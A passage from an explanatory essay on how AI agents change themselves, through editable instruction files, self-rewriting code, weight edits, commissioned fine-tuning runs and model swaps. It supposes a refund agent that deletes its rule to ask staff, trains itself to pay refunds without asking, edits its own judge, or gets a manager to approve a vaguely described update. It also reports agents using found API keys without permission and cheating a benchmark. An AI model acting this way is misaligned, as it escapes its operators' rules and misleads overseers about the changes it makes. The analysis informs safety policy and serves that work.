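These gains depend on good feedback. On a financial labelling task, the agent had no correct answers to check its work against and no other reliable sign of success, and its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% as it took notes on its unverified work. On a related task, calculating with financial formulas, its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% even without correct answers to check against. The refund agent gets customer ratings as feedback, but these would favour notes that lead to more refunds.

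The model writes every entry in ACE, and the merging code adds each one without testing whether it helps, which is one reason ACE needs less computation than GEPA. People designed the three roles and the merging rules, and they can read the playbook and delete entries from it. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that also lets an agent revise the procedure for building the notes. It reports that this method took 4.8 times fewer rollouts than ACE to reach a higher score on the training tasks.

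### Deployed agents with editable files

Some agents already in use keep their instructions and memory in files they can edit. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025, and the later competitors NanoClaw and Hermes make an agent's identity, memory and personality editable in the same way.

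An OpenClaw agent has a folder of text files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the main ones:

- AGENTS.md contains the operating instructions, including rules of behaviour and priorities.
- SOUL.md sets the agent's persona, tone and behavioural boundaries.
- IDENTITY.md gives its name and a description of itself.
- MEMORY.md holds lasting facts, preferences and important decisions.

The agent also has a folder of skills. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) notes that these may include scripts that run directly on the owner's computer without a language model inspecting them first. A skill can therefore change what the agent can do as well as what it has been told.

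*ZoneClaw* (2026) explains that these files persist between sessions, that the agent can edit them, and that OpenClaw loads them into later sessions. Accounts differ on when OpenClaw loads the files, so an edit might take effect at once or only in the next session. *Agents of Chaos* reports that OpenClaw inserts them on every turn of a conversation, while *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports that they enter the system prompt when a session starts. For older material, OpenClaw also has a database of text fragments that the agent can search by meaning, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

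If the refund agent ran on OpenClaw, the rule about asking staff would probably be a line in AGENTS.md, which the agent could delete with its ordinary file-editing tool. OpenClaw can hold high-risk tool calls until a person approves them, but an owner who required approval only for dangerous commands might never see a change to a text file.

The agent controls only part of its context. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which includes a reading of OpenClaw's code from June 2026, found that the host program or its developer decides which files go into the system prompt, how much space they get and how to compress a long conversation. The model can write the files' contents.

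Taobao Live, a Chinese live-video shopping service, keeps a person in charge of a similar process. Its digital presenters answer viewers' questions, and their skills, prompts, tools and automatic checks can all change without retraining. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (TaoLive AIGC LLM Team, 2026) describes a loop in which AI groups the failures, diagnoses them and proposes edits. A developer confirms the plan, runs the evaluation and decides whether to deploy the new version.

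In a test on 482 development questions, with the model's weights fixed, the first round of edits raised accuracy from 82.40 to 92.13 but made the replies less effective. The second round fixed that and raised accuracy to 92.55. Two more rounds added rules for rare cases but reduced accuracy, effectiveness or both, so the developers kept the second version instead of the last.

A model's weights also affect how well such edits work. The TaoLive team needed a small, fast model for live use, and found that training it on one fixed scaffold damaged its general ability to follow instructions. They trained it instead on many altered scaffolds, with renamed tools and rewritten skills. On a test with changed scaffolds, its score rose from 75.4 to 94.6. After training a model this way once, a company can make many changes to the model's behaviour by editing text.

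### Rewriting tools and control code

An agent that can program can edit the program that runs it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) was an early demonstration. It adapts Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, which required a proof that a change would be an improvement, by testing the change instead.

The system started with one simple programming agent. It consisted of a frozen model, a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files, and the code connecting them. Each round then went through these steps:

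1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A model analyses the parent's test logs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

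A new agent can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a change that does not help at first may make a later one possible. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. The system improved less when the researchers removed the archive, so that it always built on its latest version. It also improved less when the original agent, rather than the improved ones, wrote all the changes.

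After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the agent's score on a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are from 2025 and used models that are now old, so the size of the gain is more informative than the level. The agent had changed its editing tool so that it replaced a particular piece of text instead of a whole file. It had also started making several attempts at a problem and using a model to choose the best one.

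The improved code also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run, the original scaffold scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%. In this case, at least, much of the gain did not depend on a particular set of weights.

The agent wrote its own edits, and an automatic check accepted them. People set the benchmark, the rule for picking parents and the way the archive was maintained, and the agent could not edit any of these. Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits. They did not change the model's weights, but suggested that a later version might rewrite its own training script.

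People had also designed the procedure that turned test logs into proposals in step 2. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and another modifies the whole program, including itself. In one run, a hyperagent built a tracker to compare scores across versions and a memory to record why earlier changes had failed.

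Two of the tasks were predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from zero to 71%. The zero is misleading, because the first agent failed only by not giving its answer in the required format. The robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the part that modifies the agent could not itself change, accuracy on papers stayed at zero and the robot score reached 0.213.

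A further experiment tested whether the system had become better at improving agents in general. The researchers took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs, froze their modifying parts, and gave them 50 attempts to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The typical result was 63% accuracy, while the original modifying part typically produced no improvement. Carrying over only the modifying part achieved almost the same gain (62 points), compared with just 10 points for the task part.

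This is recursive self-improvement in the stricter sense, but it did not lead to runaway progress. After 200 rounds in which every part could change, hyperagents that started with the earlier improvements reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

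The hyperagent approach has held up better than GEPA on a newer model, with gains of 1.8 to 6.6 points in Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4. But they also found that each of the sixteen agents produced by the four methods they tried could no longer solve some tasks that the original agent had solved at least once in eight attempts. One agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 points even though it could no longer solve ten such tasks.

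### Changing what the model gets to see

A scaffold also controls which information reaches the model during a long task. It may shorten a tool's output, summarise the early part of a conversation, or pass only some of the facts to a helper agent. ContextEvo, a 2026 system, edits these rules. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, call them the context policy, P. If I is all the information that has entered the system by step t, the model's context and next action are:

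c = P(I), a ~ M(· | c)

The fixed model M produces action a with a probability that depends on the context c, so changing P can change the action even when the available information stays the same.

Suppose the refund agent fails to ask staff after a very long conversation. The model may have reasoned badly, or the scaffold may have dropped the rule when it summarised the conversation. ContextEvo tries to distinguish between such cases. It reads the task record in segments, keeping a running note, and reconstructs what information the model had at important decisions. It then compares failed runs with successful ones. If the cause is still unclear, it replays a single decision several times with the original context and several times with an edited one. If the model asks staff when the missing rule is restored, the context policy is a likely cause.

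An editor then changes the policy, within safety constraints that people have fixed. The same model acts, analyses the failures, replays the decisions and writes the edit. The editor can make a change only if the analysis supports it. The replay shows how the next action changes, but not whether the whole task will go better.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two rounds of edits raised scores on held-out tasks in all three benchmarks:

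| Benchmark | Original scaffold | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks in a computer terminal | 40.4% | 45.0% |
| Software engineering | 72.3% | 75.4% |
| Difficult searches | 82.7% | 85.7% |

With another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, the first round raised the held-out score by 4.5 points on terminal tasks but lowered it by 3.1 on software engineering and 6.1 on searches. The edits also suited particular kinds of work. Both models did worse on software engineering when Li and colleagues applied the policy from the terminal tasks.

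The replay step seems to guard against lessons that are too narrow. Without it, the agent did slightly better on the terminal tasks it had learned from, scoring 48.6% instead of 47.0%, but its score on held-out tasks fell from 43.1% to 35.3%. An agent that judged its edits only by the tasks that prompted them would have chosen the version that did worse on held-out tasks.

Turning the same experience into skill files worked less well. On the terminal benchmark, adding skills lowered the average score from 0.417 to 0.370, while ContextEvo raised it to 0.448. The agent opened a skill file in only 20 of the 44 runs that the researchers could inspect. A saved skill has no effect unless the agent loads it, whereas the context policy applies at every step.

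### Who admits the change

The systems differ most in how a change gets accepted:

| System | Who writes the edit | What admits it | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | A language model | A higher score on a few tasks | Tasks, score, feedback, selection rule |
| ACE | The agent's own model | Merging code, with no test of whether the note helps | The three roles and the merging rules |
| OpenClaw | The agent or its owner | Usually nothing beyond permission to write the file | Which files load and how much space they get |
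| TaoLive | AI proposes edits | A developer | Evaluation procedure and release decision |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent | A check that it runs and can still edit code | Benchmark, archive, choice of parents, how proposals arise |
| Hyperagents | The agent, with an editing procedure it can revise | Automatic tests | Tasks, evaluation, choice of parents |
| ContextEvo | The agent's own model | Evidence from failed runs and replays | Safety constraints, tasks and score |

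A ban that covered only weights would allow all of these edits, while one that required a human to approve each change would allow only some. TaoLive would probably comply with the second rule, although its developers rely on AI to diagnose problems and propose edits. In most of the other systems, people approve the procedure in advance and then let it accept individual changes.

Wang and colleagues found that stricter criteria for admitting new versions could throw out useful ones. They also compared several agents as starting points for further changes, and the highest-scoring agent did not lead to the largest average improvement in any of their four comparisons. Developers who want rapid progress therefore have a reason to admit versions that look mediocre, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

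People also choose which parts the agent can't change. The hyperagent researchers kept the agent from changing the choice of parents in their main experiments but allowed it in preliminary ones. At TaoLive, the judge that scores the presenters' replies is itself an agent with an editable scaffold. If the refund agent could edit its own judge, it could make almost any later change pass.

The choice of model can also be a setting in the scaffold. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* found that an OpenClaw agent can change which model its current session uses. An agent that did this would run on different weights without training or editing any.

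## Can an agent obtain new weights without editing its own?

An agent can get new weights by switching to another model or by buying a training run from a company. By contrast, a weight-only rule plainly covers an AI that edits its own weights. In November 2026, researchers reported what they believe to be the first example of an AI doing this.

### Models that edit their own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let an open model with 27 billion weights read and change them, and asked it to fix its own failures on mathematics problems. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 problems it had never seen from 57.2% to 63.8%.

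A session starts with a report on how the model did on 256 practice problems. The model then takes one action per turn. It can run Python code that reads or replaces weights, or answer practice problems with and without its current edit. It can also read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. When the model selects an edit to keep, the researchers' software tests it once on problems that the model could not use during the session. The model then submits or withdraws the edit.

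Most of the model's wrong answers were unfinished. Of all its answers, 42.8% were wrong, and 33.6% were counted wrong because the model was still reasoning after 16,384 tokens. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The best edit added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in 48 layers, and the share of unfinished answers fell to 26.1%. That drop is slightly larger than the gain in accuracy, so the edit probably helped the model finish in time rather than teaching it new mathematics.

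An earlier session shows more of the method. The model compared its hidden states at layer 8 on 20 answers that it had finished and 20 that it had not, and took u, the direction from one group's average to the other's. It then weakened that direction in the two matrices W through which the layer writes its output:

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀW

This removes 5% of whatever the matrix writes along u and leaves the rest alone. Accuracy on the 490 problems rose by 1.1 points.

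To rule out hidden training, Fan and colleagues had their software block gradients, the calculations that determine how training adjusts each weight. The software also stopped the model's code from loading another model or using the network. They chose the test problems and the success threshold in advance, and had both versions answer each problem eight times with the same random seeds. A gain as large as 6.6 points would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 such tests.

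Still, the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Five of the eight sessions ended without an edit, and one of the three edits the model submitted made no significant difference. Smaller models of the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. One with 9 billion weights fell from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues also stress that accuracy rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started from the original weights, and the check before submission compared each edit with the original model, not with the edit already in use. Nothing in this design makes later edits better than earlier ones, and three results in random order will be in ascending order one time in six.

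*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from much the same team, comes closer to an agent that changes itself on the job. A 27-billion-weight agent does chores in a text simulation of a household. Between stretches of work, it studies its record and tries to improve its weights, starting each attempt from the weights left by the last. In four attempts it kept one edit, to a single matrix. With the edit, it completed 45.2% of held-out tasks, compared with 41.6% without it. This agent also had trouble finishing, because many of its replies hit the length limit before they reached an action.

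### Ordering a training run

Most commercial agents can't edit their weights in this way, because the provider keeps the weights on its own servers. They may still be able to order new ones. If the refund agent had access to a fine-tuning API, a commissioned run could go like this:

1. The agent goes through its past conversations and writes training examples in which it pays small refunds immediately.
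2. It picks a base model and a few settings, such as how many times to go through the examples and how strongly each one should affect the weights.
3. It sends all this to the provider, using the delivery company's account.
4. The provider's computers train the model, store the result and return a name for it.
5. The agent writes that name into its configuration file.

From the next conversation on, the agent runs on different weights, though it has never read or written one.

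In many cases the provider trains only an adapter, usually by a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the base model uses a matrix W, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many. W stays as it was, so the provider can serve many customers from one copy of the base model.

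The household agent's edit also had this form. It added to one matrix the product of a single column of numbers and a single row, and an adapter with one column in B and one row in A could hold exactly the same change. Read literally, a weight-only rule would cover the change if the agent wrote it into W, but might not if a provider stored it next to W, even though the two agents would behave the same way.

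### What the fine-tuning services offer

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. According to the company, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since May 7, 2026. On July 2 it also shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

OpenAI offers few models for fine-tuning. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* listed only variants of GPT-4.1 for training on examples, and o4-mini for reinforcement learning. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. A customer who ordered a run just before the deadline could use the new weights for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agreed to provide dedicated capacity.

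Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Tessl, a software company, reports that enterprise customers can fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, became generally available in December 2025 and lets customers train LoRA adapters for a range of open-weight models, including very large ones. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that models trained with LoRA often give somewhat worse answers than fully fine-tuned ones, though Thinking Machines Lab says its version of LoRA can match full fine-tuning.

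Tinker gives customers unusually detailed control over training. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* contrasts it with services where customers upload data and wait. With Tinker, the customer's own program determines what goes into each batch of examples, how large each adjustment is and when to test the model. The program calls one function to compute gradients and another to update the adapter, and Tinker's servers do the arithmetic. An agent that can write Python could run this whole loop and so direct each update to the weights.

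The providers write their documents for customers. OpenAI's restrictions apply to organisations and depend on each organisation's past use. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) binds anyone who accesses, downloads or uses the weights the company makes available, including modified versions. People who do so through Tinker must also follow its service terms.

Hall's *Tinker Terms Readiness Checklist* summarised those service terms when Tinker launched. Customers own their datasets and the changes that fine-tuning makes to a base model, and they are responsible for using the results lawfully. The company may access or remove content to protect the service. Hall reads this as allowing the company to act without requiring it to, so an agent's order might go through without anyone at the company looking at it. Providers have some reason to check, because fine-tuning can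 weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it.

### How well agents can train models

SEAL, a 2025 system, was an early case of a model preparing its own training. According to Fan and colleagues, the model writes fine-tuning data and settings for the update, and ordinary training then changes its weights. Before this, reinforcement learning teaches the model to write useful training data. The model contributes text, as it would if it commissioned a fine-tuning run, but the researchers' program does the training instead of a commercial provider.

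A more recent test, *PostTrainBench* (2026), measures how well agents can carry out all of post-training, the stage that turns a raw "base" model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model and ten hours on one high-end graphics processor to raise the model's score on a target test. In the first results, from March 2026, the best agent's models scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions.

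By early November the gap was much smaller. The current edition uses one base model, Qwen3-4B, and six tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, give these weighted averages:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 15.49 |
| Trained by GPT-6 Astra | 50.81 |
| Trained by Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.68 |
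| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 61.23 |

So the best agent closed about five sixths of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. Its model beat the developer's on writing, health questions and programming. Most of the remaining gap was in difficult mathematics, where the agent's model scored 25 and the developer's scored 53.

With more time and hardware, agents have closed the gap. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight graphics processors, worked on a 4-billion-weight base model for 104 hours, at a total cost of about $12,000. The resulting model scored 48.2 on tests the agents did not know existed, compared with 47.9 for the developer's version. The agents could not use a stronger model as a teacher, although much of the public data they trained on had come from stronger models. They noticed problems with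 the format and difficulty of their data but rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

Zheng and colleagues trained a model to be a better trainer. They collected full records of 350 training experiments and fine-tuned GLM-5.3, an open model, on them. The average score of the models that GLM-5.3 trained then rose from 36.56 to 48.24. GLM-5.3 had helped select its own training data by judging which decisions in the records were good enough to learn from, and leaving out the bad ones accounted for 2.63 points of the gain. People still designed and ran the process. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) has a similar aim and builds a large supply of training tasks for agents to learn from.

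In the PostTrainBench and Athanor results, the agents trained a model much smaller than their own. Claude Opus 5.5 would gain nothing overall by moving to a 4-billion-weight model. A commissioned training run makes more sense for an agent with one narrow job, such as refunds, as Meituan's *CARE* results suggest. It is also more useful to an agent that already runs on an open-weight model, since the agent can order further training of that model.

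### The same agent or a successor?

Suppose the refund agent orders a fine-tuning run and switches to the resulting model. The new model keeps the old agent's name, instructions, notes, tools and open cases, so staff would probably call it the same agent after an update. But if the agent is its weight file, it has produced a successor without modifying itself.

If this file view is applied strictly, a rule against self-modification covers almost nothing. Even the 27-billion-weight model in the mathematics study never altered the weights it was running on. Its edits applied only to separate test runs, and the changed version was a new set of weights that someone could load afterwards. In another experiment, the model repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten some weights with noise, which on the file view is one agent repairing another. The copy's accuracy rose from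 zero to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

Identifying the agent with its job also raises a problem, because the company can run both versions at once and send half its customers to each. Both would have the same notes and instructions, so we would have no more reason to call one the original than the other.

Research on self-improvement mostly doesn't distinguish between an agent modifying itself and creating a modified successor. Ren and colleagues trace concrete algorithms for self-improvement to Schmidhuber's 1987 work, in which a system generates and tests modified descendants of itself. If the concern is what the next version can do, it hardly matters whether that version is the same agent. A rule could cover successors explicitly, as the IDAIS red line does.

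### Who made the change?

A commissioned run divides the work among several parties, and other ways of getting new weights divide it differently:

| Case | Who chose the change | Who computed the new weights | Who put them to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The household agent edits a matrix | The agent | The agent | The agent's own software |
| The refund agent orders a run | The agent | The provider | The agent |
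| A manager orders a run at the agent's request | The agent and the manager | The provider | The manager or the agent |
| The agent names a different model in its configuration | The agent | Nobody; they already existed | The agent |
| The provider retires a model and the company moves to another | The provider and the company | Nobody; they already existed | The company |

The provider has the weakest claim to be the author of the change, even though its computers did all the training. It followed instructions and may not know what the examples were for. Similarly, in *Athanor*, the agents made every research decision, while separate software ran the jobs and stored the results. Zhou and colleagues credit the agents with the trained model, and it would be odd to credit the software. A provider that screened the data and chose the settings itself would have a stronger claim.

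The contract makes the account holder responsible. If the refund agent's new model breaks the law, the delivery company can't blame the agent, because under the service terms the order was the company's own. Some laws also make a customer responsible for a modified model once the change uses enough computing power. But a company can be responsible for a change without having made it. The delivery company may be fully liable for a training run that none of its staff knew about.

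Account records can also identify the wrong party. In *PostTrainBench*, some agents found API keys and used them without permission to generate training data. An agent that used a found key at a fine-tuning service could order a job under the account of someone who wasn't involved.

Whether a change counts as *self*-modification depends mostly on what the agent itself did. Ren and colleagues' definition requires the system itself to obtain a change and commit it. An agent that orders a training run and then points its configuration at the resulting weights has done both, regardless of who owned the computers, so the commissioned run counts as self-modification.

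The case is harder to judge when a person places the order. Suppose the refund agent prepares 2,000 examples and asks a manager to start the job. The manager might read some of them, see that they teach the model to pay without asking, and agree because confirming small refunds wastes staff time. Then the company has changed its own policy at the agent's suggestion. Or the manager might see only a message about a routine quality update and click "start". The examples, the base model and the outcome are the same, but in the second case only the agent knew what would change.

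To tell these versions apart, it is more useful to ask whether the manager understood the effect and could realistically have refused than to ask who caused the change. In both versions, the run needed both the agent's request and the manager's click. A ban on changes that an AI makes "on its own", as in the reported summary of Khanna's bill, might cover neither version. An agent could then get around the ban by asking a person to make the change, unless the wording also covered changes that an agent brings about through other people.

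### Changing one line

The simplest way for an agent to get new weights is to edit the line of its configuration that names its model, which requires no training. An OpenClaw agent can similarly change the model for its current session. Thinking Machines Lab advertises that moving from a small model to a large one on Tinker requires changing only a single string in the code.

On the *PostTrainBench* benchmark, an agent would raise the score by almost 46 points by replacing the name of the Qwen3-4B base model with the name of the developer's finished version. The best agent gained 38 points in ten hours of training. Some agents downloaded finished models instead of training their own, which *PostTrainBench* counts as cheating.

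Agents already make such changes as routine maintenance. When OpenAI retires a model, its documentation advises developers to ask Codex, the company's coding agent, to move their project to the recommended replacement. Nobody would call this self-modification if the project is an ordinary app, but the refund agent could make an identical edit to the file to move itself to a new model.

A weight-only rule handles this case badly. The agent has only edited a short piece of text in its scaffold, and no weights anywhere have changed, yet its new weights may have nothing in common with its old ones. The rule plainly counts the household agent's change to a single matrix as self-modification, but an agent that swapped its entire model this way would not have edited any weights.

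## Can added text do what a weight change does?

Researchers at Google proved in 2025 that, at any single step, adding text to a model's context has exactly the same effect as some change to its weights. This looks awkward for a rule that forbids changing weights but allows changing text, though the equivalence is limited. The equivalent weight change differs from one step to the next, so no single edit to the weights can exactly replace a prompt. Text also can't reproduce every weight change, at least in small models, where training can add abilities that no prompt brings out of the original model.

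### Text as a temporary weight change

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, an attention stage first collects information from earlier tokens, drawing on some more than others, and produces a list of numbers. A feed-forward stage then multiplies that list by a matrix of weights, W, and processes the result further. Extra text affects the current token only through the attention stage, so a suitable change to W might make up for removing the text.

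Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out what that change is. Let v be the attention output without the extra text and v′ the output with it. After multiplication by W, the text has shifted the result by

δ = Wv′ − Wv

The aim is a matrix Δ that produces the same shift when the text is gone, so that (W + Δ)v = Wv′. This requires Δv = δ, and the following matrix does the job:

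Δ = δvᵀ / ‖v‖²

Here δvᵀ is the column δ multiplied by the row vᵀ, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v, which equals vᵀv. Therefore

Δv = δ(vᵀv) / ‖v‖² = δ

and the rest of the layer receives the same numbers as before. The only condition is that v is not all zeros. A matrix of this kind, one column times one row, has the same form as the household agent's edit to its own weights.

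For example, let W leave the first number unchanged and double the second. Without the text, v = (1, 1) and Wv = (1, 2). Suppose the text changes the attention output to v′ = (2, 1), so that Wv′ = (2, 2). Then δ = (1, 0) and ‖v‖² = 2, which gives a Δ with first row (0.5, 0.5) and second row (0, 0). With the text removed and Δ added to W, the first number is 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 and the second is 2 × 1 = 2, which is the same result as with the text.

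If the text is the refund agent's note about small refunds, and v = (1, 1) came from a complaint about a missing drink, a complaint about cold food might give v = (1, −1) instead. The same Δ then produces (0.5 − 0.5, 0) = (0, 0), so it has no effect, although the note itself might still have affected the answer. This happens because the formula picks the smallest of the many matrices that satisfy Δv = δ for the first complaint, and that matrix leaves W's effect unchanged in every direction at right angles to (1, 1), including (1, −1).

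Dherin and colleagues proved that running a model with a prompt gives the same answer as making this weight change, but a model given a prompt performs only the first calculation, and its weights stay the same. When they ran both calculations on a ten-layer transformer that solved simple regression problems, the results agreed to about six decimal places.

### A new patch for every token

The formula needs additions to fit a commercial model. In a real layer, the attention output is also added directly to the feed-forward stage's result, so the text influences the layer's output through a second path that a change to W doesn't affect. Dherin and colleagues compensated by changing a list of constants that the layer adds to its output, but some models, including Google's Gemma models, have no such constants.

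Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found that Gemma's layers have another set of adjustable numbers that can do this, which scale the feed-forward output before it rejoins the other path. The proof then patches the layers in order. Patching the first layer makes its output the same as it would be with the text, so the second layer starts from the right input and can be patched too, and so on. The method also covers Llama, Mistral and several other families. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, independently extended the original result to every token position and every layer, though still for only one step of generation.

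Goldwaser and colleagues tested their patches on Gemma 3 with a prompt that asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars by an annoyed robot. They gave the prompt to the original model and compared its output with that of a patched model, which had no context but received newly calculated weights before each token. With 32-bit numbers, both models chose the same token every time. In a less precise 16-bit format, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more numerically stable version of the patch raised this to 100%. The patches also worked on another model, Falcon, and on prompts that included an image.

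Calculating these patches still requires the prompt, because the software has to run the original model on the full text for each one. Each new patch must also incorporate the words the model has written so far. Goldwaser and colleagues present the result as a way to understand what a prompt does, and they don't claim that transformers work this way internally.

### A single patch for every query

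To store its note permanently in its weights, an agent would need one patch that works for all queries, and an exact one may not exist. In the small example, suppose the note always adds 1 to the first number of the attention output, so the required shift is δ = (1, 0) for every query. A matrix with first row (1, 0) and second row (0, 0) gives this shift for v = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), but it gives (0, 0) for a third query, v = (0, 1). No other matrix would work, because the first two queries determine all four of its entries.

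Here, a constant of (1, 0) added after W would solve the problem, because the shift never varies. In a real model it does vary, so Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, combined a constant with a matrix. They ran the model on example inputs with and without an instruction and used the average shift in the attention output as the constant. For the matrix, they chose the M that minimises

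Σ ‖Mvᵢ − δᵢ‖²

where vᵢ and δᵢ are the attention output and the required shift for example i. The result is a lasting edit that approximates the instruction. With a one-billion-weight Gemma model, accuracy was as follows:

| Task | Instruction in context | Patched weights, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
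| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recall 32 invented facts | 100% | 91% |

The patch for multiplication needed only ten examples. The patches for invented facts did much worse when questions were worded differently from those used to calculate the patches. Keeping the facts in a prompt has the advantage of not relying on a patch fitted to one kind of question.

### What training can install and a prompt cannot

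Every prompt has a matching weight change at each step, but not every weight change necessarily has a matching prompt. One reason is that there may be too few prompts. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) describes a model that reads one prompt token and one user token and replies with one token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V possible prompts but Vⱽ ways to assign a reply to each user token. If V is 10, there are ten prompts and ten billion assignments. Allowing longer prompts increases the number of prompts, but many of them may produce the same behaviour in a given model.

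Attention imposes another limit. Each token divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it reads. If a prompt takes a share s, then

new attention to word j = (1 − s) × old attention to word j

Suppose that "tomato" gives 60% of its attention to "salad" and 20% to "soup". Adding a prompt that takes up half the attention reduces these to 30% and 10%, so "salad" still gets three times as much as "soup". Training can reverse the order by changing the weight matrices that compute attention. The ratio is exactly preserved only within a single layer. A prompt can alter how later layers distribute attention by changing their input, but Petrov and colleagues argue that training can still make changes there that a prompt can't.

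"When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?" reports an experiment on a tiny transformer trained to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning got it to sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning, which inserts trainable lists of numbers before the input at every layer and is more powerful than writing a prompt, reached 0%.

Prefixes did much better when the model had already learned the skill. A model trained on four tasks, but not told which one to do, scored at least 90% on any of them with the right prefix. With a prefix, a larger model could combine two skills, sorting a list and adding one to each number, with 93% accuracy. But it scored 1% on counting how often each number appeared, which required a skill it had never learned. In a smaller model, a LoRA adapter reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored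 zero.

Large models have been trained on far more tasks than these toy models, so a short instruction is normally enough to make one sort in either direction. The refund agent doesn't need a new skill either. Any model that can call the payment tool after asking staff can call it without asking, so a prompt or a note may be enough to change its behavior. The limits on prompting matter more for an agent trying to gain a new ability.

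It is also unclear how far the attention-based explanation applies to large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes could substantially change attention patterns in large language models and still perform badly, which suggests that something else limited their performance.

Another limit comes from what a model learned in training. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) uses a model trained to predict coin flips, with every degree of bias equally common in training. Flips in the prompt narrow its estimate towards one degree of bias. Suppose a coin is known to land heads either 20% or 80% of the time. An ideal predictor would consider only those two possibilities, but no sequence of flips can make this model do so. Even soft prompts, which are optimised lists of numbers, could not fully overcome the problem, whereas training the weights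 gave more flexibility.

### Why some proofs seem to show the opposite

Other theorems appear to show that prompts have unlimited power. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that adding a prefix to a single attention head, one of the units in the attention stage, can be enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a transformer with fixed weights that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt.

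These results don't contradict the limits, because they show only that suitable weights exist. Someone who can choose the weights freely can build a transformer that treats its prompt as a program, much as a computer runs different software on the same chip. Ordinary training may never produce such weights, and the sorting model didn't have them.

Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that special weights aren't necessary. Given a soft prompt, even a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of functions. In their construction, the prompt works like a table of sample points and answers. The attention stage averages the answers from the points closest to the query, so almost all the knowledge is in the prompt.

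Such a table can get very long. For a reasonably smooth function that varies in d independent directions, the bound on the error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of points in the table. With ten directions this is n^(−1/6), so halving the bound takes 64 times as many points. An agent that can edit only text files also can't write a soft prompt, because the numbers in a soft prompt needn't correspond to any words.

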